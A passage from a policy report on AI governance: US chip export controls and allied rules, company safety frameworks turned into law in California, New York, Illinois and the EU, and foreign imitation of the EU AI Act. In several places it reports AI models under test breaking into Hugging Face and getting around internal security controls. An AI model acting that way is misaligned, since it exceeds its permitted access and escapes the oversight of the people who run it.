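American jurisdiction gave other governments a reason to pass similar rules, because doing so could keep American officials out of their companies' sales. In 2023 the US government claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contained American components. The Netherlands added those machines to its own export control list in September 2024, and ASML then had to apply for licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made goods again, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes, but it exempted chip-making equipment exported from countries with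 comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

The United Arab Emirates accepted conditions in return for chips. G42, its main AI company, was already removing Chinese hardware by the end of 2023, before Microsoft invested in it. When the two governments announced a large data-centre project in May 2025, the White House said that the Emirates had committed to align their national security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology. In July 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, would no longer need licences for AI chips. The Emirates became the first Arab country in the favourable export category A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Companies without approval may still need a licence, since Holland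 & Knight list a requirement for the Emirates that exempts only transactions among certain preapproved entities.

### Coercion, shared security or a bargain?

Malaysia's rules meet most of the test for coercion. Reuters identifies the pressure, and Bloomberg reported earlier in July 2025 that the United States was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

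Under the November rule, when BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it weighs how effective that country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a lower status in the American system. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips by copying American controls, and risks punishment if it does nothing.

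However, there is no public record of Malaysia refusing a permit rule before it adopted one. Its ministers also had their own reason to keep smugglers out, since they want investors to trust the country. But coercion better explains the rule's timing and its focus on American chips, because a government worried mainly about its reputation could have covered every advanced chip.

Shared security interests explain more in Japan and the Netherlands. Japan has its own strategic rivalry with China, and the Dutch government told its parliament that advanced lithography could contribute to foreign weapons. But both governments acted after the United States asked them to, and both countries have companies that earned a lot from China. American pressure probably determined when they acted, and their own security interests made the request easier to accept.

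The Emirati case is closest to a bargain, and the terms went well beyond chip security. Freifeld reports that the reasons for the easing in July 2026 were decades of cooperation against Iran, help during the American and Israeli strikes that year, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. In November the Commerce Department announced a partnership with Qatar that allows chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars, according to I-Connect007.

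Malaysia passed chip controls but still became one of the five countries that need licences, while the Emirates gained licence-free access for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their controls. A government comparing the two might conclude that military cooperation and investment improve its access more than a well-drafted permit rule does. That would weaken the incentive BIS created when it decided to take each country's export controls into account.

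### Does pressure breed evasion and rival chips?

Critics of the controls argue that companies find ways round them and that customers turn to Chinese chips. The history of the rules supports the first claim. When the United States restricted sales to China, data centres in Southeast Asia filled with chips for Chinese customers. Much of this trade was apparently legal at the time, but some may not have been. Johari has faced questions about Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, after allegations that it may have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed said it took its export obligations "extremely seriously". The minister said on 12 November that he had no plans to investigate the subsidiary, but later that month said agencies were verifying the matter and referred questions about a police investigation to the Home Minister.

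Malaysia will struggle to check what happens inside data centres. In late November, its trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the chips. Electricity figures are a poor substitute because nobody can reliably work out from them how many chips a building contains.

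The new rule also doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because it restricts exports, and the National Law Review concludes that a Chinese company can still legally rent them. BIS might prefer this, since American authorities can investigate a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor. But some of the business Malaysia loses could then go to the United States, which makes it harder to persuade Malaysians that the rule is only about security.

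The evidence on rival chips is more mixed. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement soon after. Customers outside China evidently have some interest in Chinese chips, though American pressure may discourage them from buying. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty gives data centres a small extra reason to buy Chinese chips, because they won't have to declare chips outside American control. Inside China, officials have discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

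Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, so the controls may have accelerated an existing policy. Chinese manufacturers also can't easily meet the demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for use in China. If that is roughly right, the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls matter a great deal to the American chip controls, because they slow down Huawei, which would otherwise benefit.

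Evasion doesn't show that the controls have failed, because a smuggled chip costs more and comes without normal support from its maker, and access to a rented one can be cut off. The critics have a stronger argument about enforcement. Washington has responded to each way round the rules by extending them to more companies and countries, and it increasingly depends on governments such as Malaysia's to monitor trade that benefits their own economies. Those governments may pass the rules that Washington wants but do little to enforce them.

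### Could this control become a safety licence?

BIS's stated reasons overlap with those behind the frontier safety laws. It says that large amounts of computing power could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and California's law covers similar dangers. A licence might seem a stronger way to prevent them than a published safety framework.

But the November rule depends mainly on who the customer is. Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 800 H100s in Thailand to train a weather model. The supplier needs a licence, because 800 of these chips come to 12.7 million TPP. An American developer that trains a dangerous model on 100,000 chips in Texas needs no licence. How carefully either company tests its model makes no difference. None of the licensing criteria that the law firms describe concerns a model's safety.

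BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it could attach safety conditions to individual licences. For example, it could require the customer to let an outside body test the finished model. Chinese companies might accept this if it reliably got them computing power, but they would have less reason to if they expected BIS to refuse them anyway.

A government that wanted to license AI training for safety would find the rule's records more useful than its licensing decisions. It would have to know who controls large groups of chips and who uses them, and suppliers now have to collect much of this information about foreign data centres. The rule's biggest gap is inside the United States, where developers train many of the most capable models and where a safety regulator would want records first.

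Countries that export nuclear technology can use access to it to promote safety as well as to keep it from others. They generally sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept international inspections, so a buyer knows what it has to do. A similar system for chips would offer computing power to any company, Chinese or American, that let inspectors see what it was training and test the result. The United States would then have to supply a rival that passed the tests, whereas the November rule exists to prevent companies in rival countries from getting that much computing power without American permission.

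## Do companies carry rules across borders before governments do?

The United States can apply its chip controls in Malaysia without approval from Malaysia's parliament. Companies can also bring a rule to a country before its legislature has voted on it, by applying the rule to a product they sell everywhere. Sometimes they write the rule too. The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois now require started as companies' own documents.

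### How a company policy became law

In September 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company would say in advance which dangerous capabilities its safeguards could not handle, test for them as its models improved, and pause if a model reached one before better safeguards were ready. Anthropic published the first such policy that month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

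Governments took up the idea almost at once. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" first in a guide to good practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

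The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Naver and G42 published frameworks, although no law in their countries required one at the time.

The EU turned the practice into a way to comply with its AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists model providers among the participants. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", IAPP reports.

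California's legislature drew openly on company practice. In the findings of SB 53, it wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The Seoul commitments may have mattered less in California than in Europe. SB 1047, which would have required a "safety and security protocol", was introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so its drafters could only have drawn on the company policies directly.

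| Element | Company policies, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets risk tiers and says what risk is acceptable | Company sets them and describes its tests |
| Duty to stop | Company promises to pause or hold back a model | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | Company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | None, but the company must review risks when deciding to deploy |
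| Publication | Voluntary | Public, with exceptions for sensitive details | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where needed | Public, with redactions |
| Enforcement | None | None | Fines for breaching the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million, including for breaking the framework |

At every step, the rules kept thresholds and let companies choose them. California can fine a large developer for breaking a promise in its framework, but the law doesn't require the developer to promise to hold back a dangerous model. The Seoul commitments asked for that promise but carried no penalty for breaking it. By 2025, legislators had seen that companies could write such frameworks and operate under them, but had much less evidence that a framework had ever prevented an accident.

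### The forecast of 2022

In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of it would have a de facto Brussels Effect, changing what companies do outside Europe. They were most confident about large American technology companies whose products the Act would class as "high-risk", a group they put at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect was likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for systems that judge creditworthiness, because those markets are more regional. They expected companies to adopt some of the Act's duties outside Europe, including risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity.

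Most of this forecast can't be tested yet, because the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules until December 2027. Evidence so far comes mainly from general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and Siegmann and Anderljung were more cautious about these. The EU's proposal had no specific duties for what were then called foundation models, and they wrote only that these "may also experience a de facto effect". They reasoned that a developer might build EU requirements into its model so that its customers' products would comply by default.

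### Who signed, and who stayed away

By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Europe's Mistral and several much smaller firms. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it.

Companies had good reasons to sign the EU code of practice that concerned only the European market. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance "through other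 means". The signatures therefore show that most large American developers would rather comply than leave the European market, which is one of Bradford's conditions for a Brussels Effect, but they don't show how those companies treat customers outside Europe, such as those in Brazil.

Companies have also delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator raised questions about privacy. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 and brought a reduced version to Europe the following March. Apple also held back several AI features in 2024 and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models excluded individuals and companies based in the EU.

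These cases count somewhat against the forecast, because they show that a company can easily separate Europe from other markets with a licence clause, without training a second model. But privacy and competition law caused most of the trouble, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

A delay can also lead a company to change its product everywhere. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI explained more fully how it trains models on users' data and let users inside and outside Europe opt out. This is a good example of a de facto Brussels Effect, although the law behind it was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018.

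The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) argues that this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety and security practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If its questions lead to better security around a model during training, customers everywhere will benefit, since the developer trains the model once. But the Commission may struggle to check the answers. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

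### Faint traces in privacy policies

The only systematic measurement so far covers a different kind of document, the privacy policy. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They compared each version with the one before, sorted the 3,463 changed sentences by subject, and compared the changes with a timeline of 18 product launches and regulatory actions.

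The GDPR's influence was clear. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, named a "data controller", a term from that law. OpenAI and Anthropic cited specific GDPR articles on moving data abroad, and several companies replaced "personal information" with the European term "personal data". The researchers found "only faint traces" of the AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned it explicitly, in a supplement on each party's responsibilities under AI laws.

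This is weak evidence against a Brussels Effect from the AI Act. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in the last month of the data, and they mostly concern technical documentation, copyright, training data and severe risks. A company could follow all of them worldwide without changing its privacy policy. For Google and Meta, Tao and colleagues also used only AI-specific documents and left out the main privacy policies, which cover far more than AI.

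Counting the names of laws can also understate their influence, because a law can influence a document that never mentions it. The study reports that OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law", and that xAI changed "U.S. privacy laws" to "applicable privacy laws". Companies that face many laws seem to prefer wording that fits all of them.

The study is better evidence about timing. OpenAI rewrote parts of its policy a month after the Italian ban, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train its Grok model. President Biden's executive order on AI produced no visible wave of edits, perhaps because it mainly addressed federal agencies. Companies changed their documents when a regulator took action against them specifically, and the Commission could not take such action under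 the AI Act's rules for AI models until a year after the study's data end.

Even the GDPR did not always lead companies to adopt one privacy policy worldwide. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, and in February 2025 xAI moved its European provisions into an addendum. A safety assessment of a single model is much harder to split by region than a privacy policy.

### One document for Sacramento and Brussels

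On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a safety document meant to satisfy several laws at once. The framework names only California's law and the EU Code as targets, as does OpenAI (2026) in the announcement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* nonetheless describes it as "expressly designed to align" with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Because New York and Illinois copied so much from California, a document that satisfies California's law should also meet most of the other two states' requirements. The framework doesn't yet commit OpenAI to the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028, and says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

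The same public text serves as the framework that the law requires in California and as the public summary of a framework in Europe. Its use as a summary in Europe suggests that the AI Office gets a fuller version.

Some parts of the framework recognisably come from California's SB 53 and others from the Code. The framework defines systemic risk to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, the same figures as SB 53. Its definition of losing control of a model also follows SB 53, covering conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. "Harmful manipulation", such as using a model to interfere in elections, comes from the Code's list of risks and isn't in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its own Preparedness Framework in 2025.

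The inclusion of manipulation is thus the best sign of European influence in the document, since OpenAI restored the subject under the Code after removing it from its own policy. The influence is limited, though, because OpenAI sets three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers watching for misuse after release to testing a model beforehand.

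The framework covers models that meet either law's definition. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, so the framework covers it because of the EU law. If OpenAI sells that model in both places, Americans get a model the company has assessed to European requirements. But OpenAI also says its Preparedness Framework, which is older than both laws, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so the company would probably have assessed the model anyway.

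Other duties apply only in Europe. OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but only for models subject to the EU Act. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance with the Code, and an American subsidiary is responsible for compliance in California. The company has combined the analysis of a model, which is expensive to repeat, but kept reporting and legal responsibility separate. This is roughly what the theory of the Brussels Effect predicts.

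### Why companies want one rule

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year complying with each of three different laws. A single law that combined the strictest parts of all three would cost it $15 million a year instead of the $30 million it pays now. The company would gain from that law, but it would gain more from a weak common law that cost $8 million. We therefore can't tell from a company's campaign for uniform rules how strict it wants them to be.

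OpenAI has tried two ways of reducing the number of AI rules. In March 2025, when more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures, it asked the federal government to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). In August, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom, asking California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

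Here a company was trying to bring a European code into American law. The critic nomadsvagabonds objected in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the Code makes public disclosure optional, while SB 53 requires it. Substituting the Code for SB 53 would have lowered California's disclosure standard while appearing to import a stricter foreign one. California accepted equivalence only for federal rules.

In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, the liability bill that would have accepted EU safety requirements. A critic named Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill set "a very weak requirement" in return for "near total protection from liability". OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company later endorsed SB 315, which required audits and offered no such protection.

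By June 2026 OpenAI was pursuing what it calls "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed that Congress write the states' frontier AI laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says that in the meantime states should copy requirements for published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these measures and hopes that a national standard will become the basis of a US-led international one.

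### Carriers or filters?

On a favourable reading, companies raise standards in the countries they enter. They published frameworks before legislators asked for them, brought them to countries without a law, and showed that requiring them was workable. OpenAI now supports audits, which cost it money. In August 2026, after models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The break-in had not triggered the state's reporting rules. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around internal security controls (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It had little reason to point out the gap in the reporting rules if it wanted only the weakest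 law it could tolerate.

The less favourable reading is that companies pass on only the rules they wrote or can tolerate. The instrument that spread most easily is the one companies invented. xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, which resembles existing company policies, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which it considered harmful, according to Outlook Business. In New York, the RAISE Act lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

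The filter better explains what the rules contain. Duties that companies had not already taken on, such as liability in SB 1047 or the audit in New York, tended to drop out, and manipulation entered OpenAI's global framework with hardly any content. The main exception is Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic had decided they could tolerate an audit. But the filter let through the EU's copyright chapter, which all 21 full signatories accepted even though no developer would have written it for itself. Evidence that they apply the chapter to models they never offer in Europe would strongly support the favourable reading, but nobody has yet produced much.

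OpenAI's request to California is harder to classify. If granted, it would also have bound the company's competitors, and OpenAI made it when it badly needed to show that it took security seriously. OpenAI could have had both motives and still been asking for a better law.

### Chinese developers

China is a useful test because its developers had little part in writing either the Code or the American laws. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none published a framework by the Paris deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, made separate commitments through a domestic industry alliance. They promised safety teams, tests by people trying to break their models, and more transparency, but did not promise to set thresholds or to hold back a model that crossed one.

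The closest Chinese equivalent of a Western framework came from a research institution. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The framework plainly resembles METR's proposal. A laboratory can adopt such a document without a commercial motive, but it can't require DeepSeek or Alibaba to follow it.

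The European market has not yet done so either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are missing from the Code's list of signatories. This may be partly because many Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, so they have less European revenue to lose than a company that sells access. The news site Arab48 (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act. It also reports that Chinese companies were among the more than 30 that the Commission asked in August 2026 about their safety and security measures.

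European and American texts have reached Chinese companies in other ways. Besides DeepSeek's use of the GDPR's vocabulary, Tao and colleagues found that clauses about user feedback in Alibaba's and xAI's privacy policies closely matched one that Anthropic published earlier. They suspect copying with light edits. No regulator required that wording, and borrowing it took almost no effort. Promising to withhold a model is far more burdensome, and China's leading developers have been much slower to copy that commitment.

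## Has the EU AI Act become the model for other countries' laws?

There is little sign that companies follow the AI Act outside Europe by choice, but legislatures could still copy it, as they did the GDPR. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) gives California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's data protection law as examples of laws modelled on the GDPR. Matching the GDPR helped countries exchange personal data freely with the EU, but matching the AI Act brings no comparable benefit.

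### What six countries took and left out

Commentators often compare the Act with laws or bills in South Korea, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru. For the EU, South Korea and Japan, the table mostly follows the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*.

| Text | Risk classes | Prohibitions | Outside assessment | Incident duties | Fines | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
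| EU AI Act | Four levels, plus rules for general-purpose models | Eight practices in the original Act | Required for some high-risk systems | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Partly in force; main high-risk duties postponed |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, with lighter duties for generative AI | None | Encouraged | Operators of the most powerful systems monitor incidents | Up to 30 million won (about $21,000) | In force since January 2026; fines on hold for at least a year |
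| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | None | None | None | None | In force since 2025 |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | Excessive and high risk | Excessive-risk uses | Mostly self-assessment | Serious security incidents | Up to R$50 million per violation | Passed by the Senate; in committee in the lower house |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | High-impact systems | No banned uses, but crimes for knowingly causing serious harm | Minister could order an audit | Actual or likely material harm | Up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | Lapsed in January 2025 |
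| Chile, AI bill | Four levels | Unacceptable-risk uses | Companies classify their own systems | Serious incidents | Fixed maximum sums | Bill in Congress |
| Peru, 2023 law and 2025 rules | High-risk and acceptable uses | Listed improper uses | – | – | – | In force |

Five of the six countries' texts sort AI systems by risk. Three also ban some uses, but Peru's is the only one of the three that is law. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, reports that analysts doubt Peru has the oversight to enforce its rules (CEPA). Japan took almost nothing from the EU Act, and the only sanction in its law is the threat of bad publicity.

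The Korean and EU laws differ less on outside assessment than some accounts suggest, including one from CEPA, which writes that start-ups under the EU Act must pay auditors before they launch anything. Crum describes the Act's procedure for high-risk systems as essentially self-certification, in which the provider checks its own system against the rules. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for products that already needed one under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. The two laws differ more clearly in their prohibitions and fines.

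Brazil's bill is one of the closest to the Act, although the Act was not Brazil's first model. In 2021 the lower house passed a bill whose original text, according to its rapporteur, followed the OECD's recommendation on AI, a statement of principles (Veja's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova marco legal para a inteligência artificial*). The Senate then started from a draft by a commission of jurists that used European-style risk levels. Its committee received 198 amendments and accepted 84 in whole or in part. Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024) reports that senators took social media algorithms off the high-risk list and made the preliminary risk assessment optional for all but generative and general-purpose systems.

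The senators also went further than the EU in one respect. Their text would make developers pay for the protected content they use to train commercial systems, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Two senators said foreign laws had inspired the debate but that Brazil had tried to go beyond them. One of them, Izalci Lucas, warned that if Brazil did not do its own work, it would depend on what happened abroad.

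The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. The speaker of the lower house expected a committee report on 9 June 2026 (TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for the report, about 40 related bills were attached to the bill, and there was no date for a vote. The bill will go back to the Senate if the lower house changes it.

CEPA counted only Canada and Brazil as drafting frameworks similar to the EU AI Act, but Canada's bill had already lapsed with the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025. Chile's law, still a proposal, combines risk classes with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) and help for small firms. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* groups Chile with Peru, Brazil and El Salvador, which enacted its own AI law in 2025.

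### South Korea's disputed law

Observers disagree most about South Korea. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, Andrews sees "some influence" from the EU in how the Korean law handles risk, human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. MLex's *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* calls the legislative process rushed and "inspired partly by the EU AI Act". But in *Korea’s New AI Law*, Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano consider the likeness superficial and argue that the Act works more like an American executive order promoting AI.

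The two laws do classify systems in much the same way. Before launching a product, a Korean company must check whether its AI is "high-impact", and 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains the steps. The AI must be used in a listed area, such as drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans or the assessment of schoolchildren. The company then considers how serious and frequent the harm could be and how much a person really takes part in the decision. Software that ranks job applicants would probably count, even if a manager approves every ranking without looking at it, while software that corrects typing errors in applications probably would not. The EU Act also lists areas and then exempts systems within them that pose no significant risk.

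The resulting duties also overlap. Providers of high-impact AI in South Korea must manage risks, be able to explain results, protect users, arrange human supervision and document what they did. The EU requires most of this and also sets rules on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Lee-Makiyama and colleagues understate the overlap when they write that the Korean law has no specific duties on transparency or record-keeping.

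The evidence that South Korea's law differs from the EU's is stronger on purpose and penalties. The Korean law provides for research funding, help for start-ups and support for data centres, and Korean businesses had hoped for even more money. It encourages certification but does not require it. The maximum fine is less than 1/1,600 of the EU's fixed maximum and applies to only three failures: not telling users that a service relies on AI, not having a local representative when the law requires one, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that wrongly decides its system isn't high-impact would not be fined for that mistake alone.

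South Korea could have borrowed from the AI Act, but Koreans wanted an AI law before the EU had proposed one. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* reports that the first AI bill reached the Korean parliament in 2020, a year before the European Commission's proposal. It stalled, partly because critics thought it favoured industry over citizens. According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the law that passed on 26 December 2024 combined 19 bills from the National Assembly elected that year. That assembly first sat nine days after EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, so the sponsors of all 19 bills could have read the finished text.

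Between 2020 and 2024, Korean legislators added the protective duties that resemble Europe's. Events in Korea could also explain why. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mentions a chatbot called iLuda, which its makers suspended in 2021 for abusive language, and a 2024 scandal over sexual images that Telegram users made with AI. These scandals might explain the duty to label AI-generated content. They don't explain a list that runs from drinking water to loan applications, which the European precedent explains better.

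Shared wording is weaker evidence here than it was between California and Illinois. The Korean and EU laws both define an AI system in terms close to the OECD's, and Almada notes that the EU incorporated the OECD definition into its text, so Korea and the EU could both have taken their wording from the OECD. The term "high-impact" isn't the EU's, and Canada's bill had used it since 2022.

There is little direct testimony from the people who wrote the Korean law. MLex and Andrews are journalists describing a resemblance or an inspiration, and no public record of contact between Korean and European drafters has settled whether the law was modeled on the EU's. The clearest reference to the EU came from a business federation after the law took effect. Citing an existing rule in the EU Act, it asked the government to hold companies that turn ordinary AI into high-impact AI responsible for the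 new risks (조, in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*). The federation wanted to protect the original developers from liability for what others did with their systems.

On balance, Korean legislators probably took the method of listing sensitive uses and attaching duties to them from the EU. They had their own reasons for wanting a law, and they largely rewrote the consequences for companies that break it. Describing the law as "modelled on the EU Act" therefore overstates the EU's influence, but Lee-Makiyama and colleagues understate it when they claim that the law draws relatively little from Europe.

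The law's first year fits this reading. The government promised to wait at least a year before investigating or fining anyone. By September 2026 the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). Companies may find the test easy, or many may not have applied it. The ministry plans to publish clearer guidelines by mid-2027. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Korea was in no position to slow down.

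Of 274 AI bills in South Korea's parliament that OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* sorts by purpose, 157 would promote AI or its use in industry and 117 would make it safer or prevent misuse. An approved amendment will require government-funded projects to share their training data from April 2027 (이, in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

### How many imitators are there?

The GDPR's record supported those who expected a de jure Brussels Effect. Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect", and Crum describes Siegmann and Anderljung as particularly confident that the Act would influence other countries' rules. People who hold this view can now cite evidence from Latin America. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, gives Chile as an example of "legislative emulation", in which a legislature adopts a significant part of the EU's text.

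Greenleaf separates this from the de facto effect, from EU law that applies directly to foreign companies, and from EU ideas that reach other countries through international agreements. The distinction affects which countries count as following the EU. Switzerland declined to copy the AI Act and is adapting its laws to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, so CEPA treats it as having chosen its own approach. Greenleaf could count the same decision as indirect EU influence if the EU shaped the convention. Norway is putting the Act into its domestic law, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, which generally obliges it to adopt EU market rules.

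CEPA finds that few countries have imitated the Act because it is hard to follow even for European lawyers, came before international work on common standards had matured, and imposes much of its cost before a product goes on sale. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore have all preferred lighter or narrower measures. CEPA added that one widely reported failure might lead governments to look for a ready-made law. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a failure, but governments have not yet rushed to copy the Act. The closest to an imitation may be a Korean bill of 3 August that would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill resembles the Commission's power to classify models with systemic risk, though its sponsors presented it as a response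 to cyber threats.

No one appears to have published a quantitative study of textual similarity between these AI laws, though one might settle part of the question. It would have to compare texts in at least five languages, and translation can create or hide matches. It would also need to exclude passages that several legislatures took from the OECD. Even then, it could miss a country that borrowed the Act's structure but wrote its own sentences, as South Korea seems to have done.

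Almada expects the Act to have some influence, but less than the GDPR, partly because many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to carry out its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Act also depends on European standards bodies to write the technical details, national authorities to inspect products and the AI Office to supervise the largest models. Copying the Act's text doesn't create these institutions. Legal experts cited by Digital Watch also worry that documentation, testing and incident reporting could strain regulators and small companies in Latin America.

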